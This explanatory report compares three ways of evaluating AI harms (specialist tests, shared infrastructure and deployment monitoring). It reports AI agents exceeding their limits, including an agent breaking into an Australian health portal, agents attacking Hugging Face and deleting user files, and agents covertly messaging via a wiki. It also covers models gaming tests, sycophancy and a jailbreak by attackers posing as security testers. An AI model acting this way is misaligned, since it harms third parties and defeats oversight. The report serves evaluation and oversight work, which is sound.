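Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The gap, measured within each experiment, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The gap disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words at a time, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation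 was, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with the non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

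When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This decay is more reassuring about foreign political influence, where a government would need to keep talking to people to change a country's politics, than about scams, where the effect needs to last only until the victim pays.

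The participants were paid volunteers who chatted with strangers, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small decision. The experiments can't show how well an AI would do against a friend or a doctor, or in a face-to-face meeting.

### Why one test couldn't replace the three

The AI does a different job in each of these experiments. It advises a beginner in the laboratory, carries out the whole attack on the network, and talks to the potential victim in the persuasion studies. The laboratory trial needs a comparison group of beginners without a model, and the persuasion studies need skilled human persuaders. In the network test, UK AISI can just check whether the model gets in. Combining the results into a single score would require deciding how many points of attitude change equal one compromised network, and any answer seems likely to be arbitrary.

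The amount of evidence needed also differs by harm. One complete run is enough to show that a model can break into a particular network, and an attacker may be able to retry after a failure. Ten runs would be useless for measuring persuasion, because people vary too much for so few runs to detect a difference of 4.6 points. In the laboratory, 153 people were too few. A common rule about sample size would therefore waste money on some harms and produce misleading results for others.

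A combined score could also hide how much a model's risk differs from one harm to another. Claude Opus 4.1 was available to the laboratory novices in the last week of their trial and was among the models in the persuasion experiments. Its generation of models out-argued skilled humans but gave novices no clear help in completing the core laboratory work. A developer that averaged the two results would probably have underestimated the risk from persuasion or overestimated the risk from novices doing laboratory work.

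The experiments do overlap in places. When a model stalls partway through a cyber range, UK AISI says it can't tell whether the model lacks hacking skill or the general ability to carry out long plans. The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come largely from producing a lot of information quickly, which is hardly specific to politics. But even if scores for different harms rise together as models improve, developers would still need a test for each harm to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold for that harm.

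Specialists who test harms separately can still learn from each other. Hong and colleagues cite earlier experiments on political persuasion as evidence that randomised trials can reveal surprises that written tests miss. The experimental method carried over to biology, but the tasks and measurements had to be new.

### How biology testers divide their own field

Even biology is too broad for a single test. The Frontier Model Forum has published a taxonomy that sorts biological evaluations by method and by what they measure. It lists three methods:

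- Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, which testers can repeat across models.
- Red-team exercises let testers adapt to the model's replies, often while playing the part of an attacker.
- Controlled studies compare people who have a model with people who don't, as Hong and colleagues did.

Testers can use these methods to measure general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, or a model's ability to carry out research steps by itself. The Forum divides hazardous knowledge further by stage of attack: having the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials, building the weapon, releasing it and amplifying the harm. Most of these tests take place before the developer adds safeguards, and separate safeguard tests then measure what a user could still get out of the model.

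The taxonomy makes it easier to see what a set of tests leaves out. The laboratory trial, for instance, is a controlled study that mostly covers the building stage. It doesn't test acquisition because the organisers supplied the materials. The Forum also lists 18 public sources on biological evaluations from 2023 and 2024. Twelve used benchmarks and six used controlled studies, with some using both. As a next step, the Forum planned to map particular threat models onto the taxonomy to find gaps.

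The methods would suit almost any harm, but dividing the process of making a pathogen into stages takes knowledge of biology. Someone without that knowledge might treat it as one task and miss that a person could know how to design a pathogen but be unable to get the materials.

However, specialists sometimes list risks outside their own subject. The Forum's example of amplification is an attacker who uses a model to run a social-engineering campaign alongside a biological attack, which makes the social impact worse without changing the physical one. Biologists have thus listed a persuasion problem, which they would presumably need people like Hackenburg's team to test.

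### Secrets that testers can't pool

The most informative test questions about biological weapons are often dangerous to publish, and so are the correct answers. Collecting them increases the danger, because a complete set of expert-approved answers on every stage of an attack would amount to a manual, and thieves could steal it all from one place. Biologists therefore have a reason to keep their material from colleagues who test for other harms, and sometimes from each other.

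The material that needs protecting varies by harm. Before Hong and colleagues published, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks and authorised publication. In persuasion research, the questions concern ordinary policy disputes and pose little danger, but the transcripts are sensitive. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 examples and kept the rest private, partly because the transcripts often contain personal data and partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. A common secrecy policy would have to be strict enough for biology, so it would keep a lot of harmless material from researchers in other fields.

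Nuclear tests are the hardest to pool. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. An outside evaluator without clearance can't see the correct answers, so it can't grade a model's responses against them. Officials with clearance can, but they may tell the developer little more than the overall result.

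Secrecy is a much better argument against sharing questions, answers and transcripts than against sharing software, because two teams can run the same program on separate computers without showing each other their material.

Security concerns can also be an excuse for withholding information. Ho and Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, accept that developers have some good reasons to withhold details of biological tests. But developers also left out things that would hardly help a terrorist, such as how hard the testers had tried to bring out a model's abilities. In one trial, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so a model's users would have needed 125%. Anthropic didn't say whether such a score was possible, an omission with no obvious security purpose.

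### When specialists' tests measure the harm badly

Specialist knowledge is a good reason for separate testing only if it produces good tests, and in June 2025 Ho and Berg found many problems with developers' biological evaluations. They reviewed eight developers, four of which appeared to have published nothing about such evaluations. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to the maximum on most of the public question sets, so further improvement would barely show.

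Some of the questions also poorly reflected what an attacker would have to do. In one part of LAB-Bench, a popular set of biology tests, the designers inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg thought more highly of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, but they still doubted that written answers could show what an amateur could do in practice. They concluded that the tests were weak evidence that models could help amateurs build biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

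That review is well over a year old, and testers have since tried several alternatives. Hong and colleagues, who cite the review, ran the kind of physical study that Ho and Berg said was probably necessary. In October 2026, UK AISI's Chem-Bio team published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, which bears on whether restricting access to those tools would work. Testers also still use question sets, such as Scale AI's chemistry test from the same month. Each of these studies covers only part of the route to a weapon.

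Specialists reply that a bad biology test should be replaced with a better biology test, because a general score would be even further from laboratory work than the questions Ho and Berg complained about. The other two fields provide some support for this view. UK AISI replaced its puzzles with simulated networks, then built a harder network when models solved the first ones. Hackenburg and colleagues added real donations because earlier work had found that an AI's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on what they do. In both cases, people who knew the subject could tell what the existing tests were missing.

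This is a good answer to the criticism that specialist tests are invalid, but a weaker one to the criticism that they are slow. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. A developer with six weeks until a release couldn't finish the eight weeks of laboratory sessions in time.

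Ho and Berg suggest running physical trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of before every release. Between trials, developers would use quick written tests and check them against the latest trial. That seems workable for biological weapons, which already attract money and specialists. Even a first trial would be hard to arrange for a harm without its own team or funder.

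## The case for shared evaluation infrastructure

Suppose a small charity wanted to find out whether chatbots help people commit benefit fraud. Before testing any models, it would need a safe place to run code the models write, a way to reach models from several companies and track the bills, and software to mark and store the answers. None of this requires knowledge of benefit fraud. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (June 2026), every team that attempts serious evaluation builds much of this infrastructure from scratch.

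People who favour shared infrastructure want to build these parts once and let everyone use them. They expect this to cut duplicated work and make results easier to compare, and they hope it will let small teams test harms that larger ones neglect. Most of them want to keep specialist tests and build them on a common base, so the case against replacing very different experiments with a single test mostly doesn't apply to them. UK AISI, for example, gives away its evaluation software but also builds cyber ranges that would be useless for testing persuasion. Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that when members of NAAIMES met in San Diego in 2025 to discuss common methods, they agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately.

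### How Inspect divides up a test

UK AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, in May 2024. The documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, divides a test into three main parts:

- A dataset is usually a table of inputs and targets. The input is what the model sees, and the target is either the right answer or guidance for marking.
- A solver gets an answer out of the model. The simplest one sends the question and collects the reply. Testers can chain several together, or use one that turns the model into an agent with tools.
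- A scorer marks the result, by comparing text or by asking a model to judge it.

The documentation's example tests whether a model can keep track of what people in a story believe. In one question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. Three solvers make the model reason step by step, answer, and criticise its own answer. The scorer then uses a model to check the final answer against the target, "pantry". The tester can run the same test on another company's model by changing the model's name in the command.

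If the test involves writing code or attacking a computer, Inspect can run the model's commands in a sandbox, and testers can set rules about which actions need approval. Each run produces a log where testers can read individual answers as well as the overall score. Another component lets a person attempt the same computing tasks, so testers can compare the model's score with a human's.

The charity would still need somebody who understood benefit fraud to write the questions and the marking guidance, but it could borrow almost everything else. It could also copy from Inspect Evals, a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests.

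Several established evaluators have moved to Inspect. Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that, it told UK AISI, "would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect, and other governments use it too. More than 240 people have contributed to the code. Apollo argues in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that the benefits compound as more developers use one framework, since they tend to want the same features and can exchange tasks more easily. For example, if Apollo improves the sandbox for its work on deceptive agents, a cyber team can use the better sandbox without having to build it.

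Most of these endorsements come from UK AISI's own announcement, and Apollo and METR already had skilled engineers. The endorsements are good evidence that Inspect saves experts time, but weaker evidence about whether a charity with no engineers could use it.

### What sharing could save

To illustrate the savings with invented numbers, suppose four teams each want to test for a different harm. Each test needs software, computing and model access, which together cost 10 units. It also needs its own threat model, tasks and experts, which cost another 5. Working separately, the teams spend 4 × (10 + 5) = 60 units. If they share the software, computing and model access, they spend 10 + (4 × 5) = 30.

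The cost of adding a fifth harm also falls, from 15 to 5. This probably matters more for coverage than the total cost, because neglected harms usually have little funding. A group with a budget of 8 could afford a test only by using the shared base.

These figures leave out the cost of fitting each test to the common system. If fitting costs 2 units per harm, the shared total rises to 38 and the fifth harm costs 7. At 7.5 units per harm, sharing saves nothing.

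The saving also depends on how much of the cost is common to all the tests. Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory and 153 participants for their trial of novices, so the harm-specific part of a test like theirs might cost 100 units instead of 5. Four such tests would cost 440 units separately and 410 on a shared base, which saves only 7%. Sharing therefore helps most with tests that run entirely on computers, and least with the physical and human experiments that specialists often find most informative.

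In the original example, the teams save 30 units, enough to test six more harms at 5 each. Coverage widens only if someone spends the savings on those tests, and a developer might prefer a harder cyber range or an earlier release. If the four teams belong to four organisations, each organisation saves only about 7.5 units and has its own priorities for spending them.

Somebody also has to pay for shared infrastructure. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls evaluation infrastructure a public good, which everybody needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. That is a decent argument for government funding, and Inspect is an example of how such funding can work.

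### Results that other people can use

Sharing software also makes it easier for testers to compare results. Testers have reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to the evaluation software. Someone who saw only one of the scores could easily have misjudged the model.

Every Eval Ever is a common format for evaluation results and a public collection of them. Each run gets a file that records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are), and what the score means. The meaning has to be recorded because a score of 0.31 is good if it measures how often a model produces toxic text but poor if it measures how often its code works. An optional second file holds the individual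 questions and answers. Converters translate results from Inspect and two other popular evaluation frameworks, so testers can keep using their own software.

By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that used 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning these tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

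A model's individual answers can be more useful than its scores. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen benchmarks on three models and compared the answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On another, the two runs had drawn different questions from the same data despite following the same procedure. In a test of dangerous capabilities, blank answers could be mistaken for evidence that a model lacks the capability, and a second team can catch that mistake only if it can see the answers.

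Biologists can use a common format even though they can't publish all their answers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for NAAIMES by Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests that evaluators keep dangerous datasets private and publish how they made and validated them, perhaps with some synthetic examples. Trusted governments could see more than the public does.

The format works best for written tests of a single model and only partly supports tests in which several agents interact. It also depends on people volunteering their results and settings, which they often fail to do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Its system combines Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, then flags missing information and shows who reported each score and whether different reports of it agree. In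 June 2026 the system covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

Reuel and colleagues found that reports omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as temperature or maximum answer length, for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. In the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results, outsiders gave an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers gave 0.0%. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

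Independent checks were also rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This threshold doesn't account for chance variation, so some of the disagreements may mean little, but it's hard to tell which without the settings.

By November 2026, the live site, *Evaluation Cards* from the EvalEval research coalition, had grown to 134,652 combinations, 78% of which lacked at least one setting. That share was lower than in June, but the collection had changed since then, so the drop does not necessarily mean that anyone had become more open.

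Outsiders produced 92% of the results on the live site, whereas developers ran 68% of the evaluations in the 75 system cards discussed earlier. This is probably because public collections draw heavily on leaderboards and outside runs, and contain few of the tests that developers use to decide on a release. A common record therefore has the least data where it would be most useful for judging dangerous capabilities.

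Batzner and colleagues suggest that their data could show which risks evaluators neglect. They do not attempt this analysis in any of their four case studies, but Reuel and colleagues have since sorted benchmarks into 18 categories, which would be a starting point for it.

### Joint tests by government institutes

NAAIMES has tried to find out whether different governments get the same result when they run the same test. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results.

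Testing the same model on the same questions doesn't guarantee comparable results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

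The scores for SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, differed for another reason. The model scored 73.3 in Britain's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States', mainly because the three countries had prompted it differently. The Americans had asked it to reason step by step and spent longer improving their instructions. If all three had used Britain's basic prompt, their results would have agreed much more closely, but they would all have underestimated the model by about nine points. Comparable scores can therefore be misleading if the common method is too weak. A shared system should let testers use stronger methods than its defaults and require them to record what they did.

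*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes a second exercise, on whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest exercise covered several harms and, although it was joint, divided them between two teams with different tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using the Moonshot software, while Britain led the cyber work, using Inspect.

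For the cyber tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task. Each then varied different settings, and members from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The choice of benchmark affected how often the models succeeded far more than any setting did. Seah and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which of the two models got worse at higher temperatures, so that finding is uncertain.

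The analysts also found faults in the tests. Keyword searches found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. One task's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The task came from a public benchmark, so anyone using the same instructions would have had the same problem. A fault in a shared test can mislead many teams, but correcting it once can help all of them.

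The fraud tests show how a smaller institute can benefit. Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and added them to a common set. Kenya and other members of a government network translated the set into eight languages, Singapore ran the tests on two models, and native speakers checked the results. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the whole set came to about 1,500 tasks. Kenya would presumably have struggled to arrange this work alone, although a charity might not get the same support from a government network.

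The common set still needed people with local knowledge. One model was 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English when it handled sensitive information. The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results thought the model was probably worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi, rather than more careful, because it had often failed to use its tools in that language. The team expected the model to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

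Marking was also hard to share. Two AI judges disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. Every country could use the same marking software, but each still needed its own human markers.

### Nineteen benchmarks for four risks

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used Inspect to run tests for several harms through one process. Their system, published in September 2026, covers the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. It uses 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks, and they ran it on 18 models.

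The Code's risks are broader than most benchmarks, so Emmerson and colleagues connected them in two steps. They assigned each benchmark to specific harms, using an existing catalogue called the MIT Risk Repository, and then assigned the harms to the four risks. Finally, they chose the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence. They accept that other experts might choose differently, and published the mapping so that people can change it.

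Each item goes through three stages. The model first answers the original version, which doesn't count towards the final score because the model may have seen the benchmark in training. It then answers four variations, such as a paraphrase, a change from formal to casual language, or a follow-up asking it to reconsider. Finally, another model writes a realistic setting for the request, with a job for the AI, background documents and some pressure to comply. A biology team and a manipulation team can both use this process without designing it themselves.

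Some models' safety scores changed substantially in the realistic settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 69.0 out of 100 on the variations to 51.5 in the realistic settings, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85.0 to 90.7. This is the strongest argument for a common pipeline, because many benchmarks test requests without context, and one piece of software can add context to all of them.

Users can also switch between a model's average score and a worst-case score, which counts only its least safe response to each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both averaged about 72.4, but their worst-case scores were 50.3 and 35.8. The worst-case score is more relevant when an attacker can rephrase a request. But some of the drop is automatic, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average.

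The rewriting worked better for some harms than for others. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation the figure was 67%, and only half of the paraphrased manipulation items passed. Most companies' models scored lowest on manipulation, but if a third of the rewritten manipulation items test something else, it is hard to tell whether the models are least safe there. Someone who studies manipulation would need to repair the items.

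Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the scores represented, but only ten said they understood what the scores didn't represent. Putting four risks on one page with letter grades makes them easy to compare, but some readers will compare them more confidently than the evidence justifies.

### Common tools and inherited categories

A shared system can run only the tests that people put into it. Emmerson and colleagues started from the EU's four risks and existing benchmarks, and they acknowledge that their system covers some harms weakly or not at all. The third joint exercise had the same limitation. Its fraud and leakage tests began with 158 tasks in English. Only Kenya's ten were written for the exercise, and the organisers took the other 148 from public benchmarks, with some adaptation.

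Sharing could even make the imbalance worse. A team that can run 200 ready-made tests in an afternoon will probably do that rather than work with an expert for months to build a new one. Harms that already have good tests would then get still more attention. A rigid common format could have a similar effect, and ISED warns that it might encourage gaming or limit innovation.

Defenders of shared tools can fairly reply that separate teams also inherit categories. Inspect has no list of permitted harms and can run a question about benefit fraud as easily as one about viruses. The people who choose the tests set the limits, and they would face much the same choices if they each wrote their own software. A mapping like Emmerson and colleagues' also makes some gaps easier to see, because it leaves a blank beside any harm that has no benchmark.

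The reply is convincing for harms that somebody has already named. Common tools would make it much cheaper to test for them, and a shared record could show who had tested for them. But a harm that nobody has thought of won't be listed in that record, even as untested, so somebody has to notice it before the tools can help.

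## The case for general monitoring

A fixed test can find only what its designers thought to look for, so people who favour general monitoring would first watch what users and AI systems actually do, and then decide which behaviour is harmful.

Some harms also develop only over time and with real users. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury et al., 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate output from its second-order effects, such as changes in how its users behave. It argues that benchmarks, most of which test one question and answer at a time, can obscure failures that appear only in deployment or over longer periods. A list of test questions can't easily show whether people will come to rely too heavily on a chatbot, for example.

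Tests before release have become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Monitoring gives developers a second chance to find them.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

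OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Staff chatted with the model, and a small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one.

None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company also hadn't told its hands-on testers to look for sycophancy, although some of them said the model felt slightly off. The other results looked good and the trial users liked the model, so OpenAI launched it.

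OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many people could have used the faulty version in those few days.

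Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, in an "alpha" phase.

This is good evidence that real use can expose a missing test, but it doesn't show that observing users is always enough. The A/B test also observed real users, and it missed the problem because it mostly measured whether people liked the model. Users' approval may have helped cause the sycophancy, since OpenAI had started training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not written a release test for it.

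### Four kinds of monitoring

Developers can study how people use a chatbot without reading conversations one by one. In Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then clusters similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title for analysts to browse. Analysts don't have to define the groups in advance, so they could notice a wave of requests for, say, forged medical certificates even if nobody had expected it. But to protect privacy, they see only groups above a minimum size, so the method suits common patterns better than rare ones.

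Misuse investigations can find rarer cases. Investigators start with a suspicious account and follow it across many conversations, which can reveal a purpose that no single message shows. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. However, an investigation can't begin until something makes an account look suspicious.

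When an AI agent acts for someone, its actions may matter more than its words. A developer can record what the agent does and have people or another model review it. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that reviews tens of millions of interactions by OpenAI's internal coding agents and flags actions that depart from the user's intent or break company policy. Such reviews can catch harm that no user asked for, including harm during training. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, recommends that people review and approve agents' actions (ASD 2026). Its advice is partly for individual users, and a company running billions of tasks would need to automate most of the review.

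Incident reporting can cover every company's models because it draws on victims, journalists and outside researchers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. In one entry, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written explanation says the event counts because it involved an AI system, the harm had happened, and the system played a pivotal part. These criteria would suit almost any type of harm. The AI Incident Database also covers different types of harm, including an AI agent's break-in and a phishing campaign that allegedly used AI to impersonate Australian welfare agencies.

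Somebody still has to notice an incident and make it public. In 2026, outside researchers found that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents' activity had stopped abruptly after visits to the site that the researchers linked to OpenAI, and that the researchers concluded the company's staff had probably known about it. According to Reuters (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the incident publicly only after press coverage and said that such cases needed more transparency. Public databases also rarely contain an agent's own records, and without them it can be hard to tell why the agent misbehaved.

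### Attackers who posed as security testers

The best-documented success for misuse monitoring is probably a case from September 2025. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and spent ten days tracing it to a group it labelled GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

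The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

A test of whether a model refuses malicious requests could easily miss this attack, because few of the requests looked malicious. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the group was making several requests a second, much faster than a person could. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims where appropriate, improved its automated filters for cyber misuse and began work on earlier detection.

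The investigation also produced information that testers could use. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A cyber range that records only whether a model gets in would capture less of this behavior.

All of this comes from Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't tell how many similar campaigns the company missed. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, not any work it may have done with another company's model.

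Anthropic's investigators have since looked well beyond cyberattacks. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The cases include fake dating apps and systems for identifying dissidents. Investigators can pursue harms that never trigger a formal release test, such as surveillance, which developers' safety frameworks tend to neglect.

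Anthropic warns that it chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they can't show which kinds of misuse are most common. In one case, a criminal stole an organisation's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The activity would presumably have seemed to the service's provider to come from a legitimate customer, which suggests a problem with watching accounts.

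### Eighty-three days in Australia

Monitoring worked much more slowly when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent, an experimental model, was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI had meant it to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, part of the national health insurance system.

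The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to the company's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

The Australian government's systems failed to detect the break-in at its health portal, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July and the company began searching its older records for other victims. OpenAI conceded that some early signals of the July attack could have triggered an earlier response (Fortune, 2026).

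OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, 83 days after the incident, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a public address for security tips. Staff read the message the following afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

OpenAI knew about the incident for more than a third of the delay before the email. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email still turned out to be wrong on one point, since it reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to warn people even with only partial information.

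Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This is the best argument for monitoring in the affair. OpenAI had kept records from June and could search them in August for behaviour nobody had noticed at the time. Monitoring customers' conversations wouldn't have helped, because the model was still in internal training and evaluation. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that it should have handled its response better.

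Searching old records is expensive, though. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using roughly 7,000 dedicated processors. Three weeks at that rate costs more than the American government's testing centre receives in a year. OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations about incidents.

### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

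When serious harm is rare, even a very accurate monitor can flag mostly harmless conversations. Suppose one conversation in a million is seriously harmful, and a monitor catches every harmful conversation but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag one harmful conversation and about 1,000 harmless ones (999,999 × 0.001).

A service with 10 million conversations a day would then get 10 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm takes a person five minutes to check, the service would need more than 800 hours of review a day, or over 100 full-time staff. The reviewers would spend nearly all their time reading innocent people's conversations.

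A second automated check can reduce the number of false alarms that reach human reviewers. If it dismisses 99% of the false alarms and none of the true ones, reviewers see only about ten false alarms for each true one. This assumes that the second check makes different errors from the first. If both models misclassify a novelist's murder scene as a real plan, it still reaches a reviewer.

The ratio also depends heavily on how common the harm is. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the same monitor raises only about one false alarm for each true one. Monitoring should therefore work better for sycophancy than for a lone user seeking help with a biological weapon. Rare attackers are easier to find if they make repeated requests, as GTG-1002 did, because each request is another chance to detect them.

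### Combining refusal rates with real use

Monitoring can also make existing tests more informative by showing how often people make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which reviews 210 safety benchmarks, propose a simple calculation:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, and the prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into the same category. If a model refuses 90% of some type of request, and that type makes up 1% of real use, the model would answer about one such request in every thousand requests of all kinds (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

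Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. They take its refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four printed results don't follow from the formula.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
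| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

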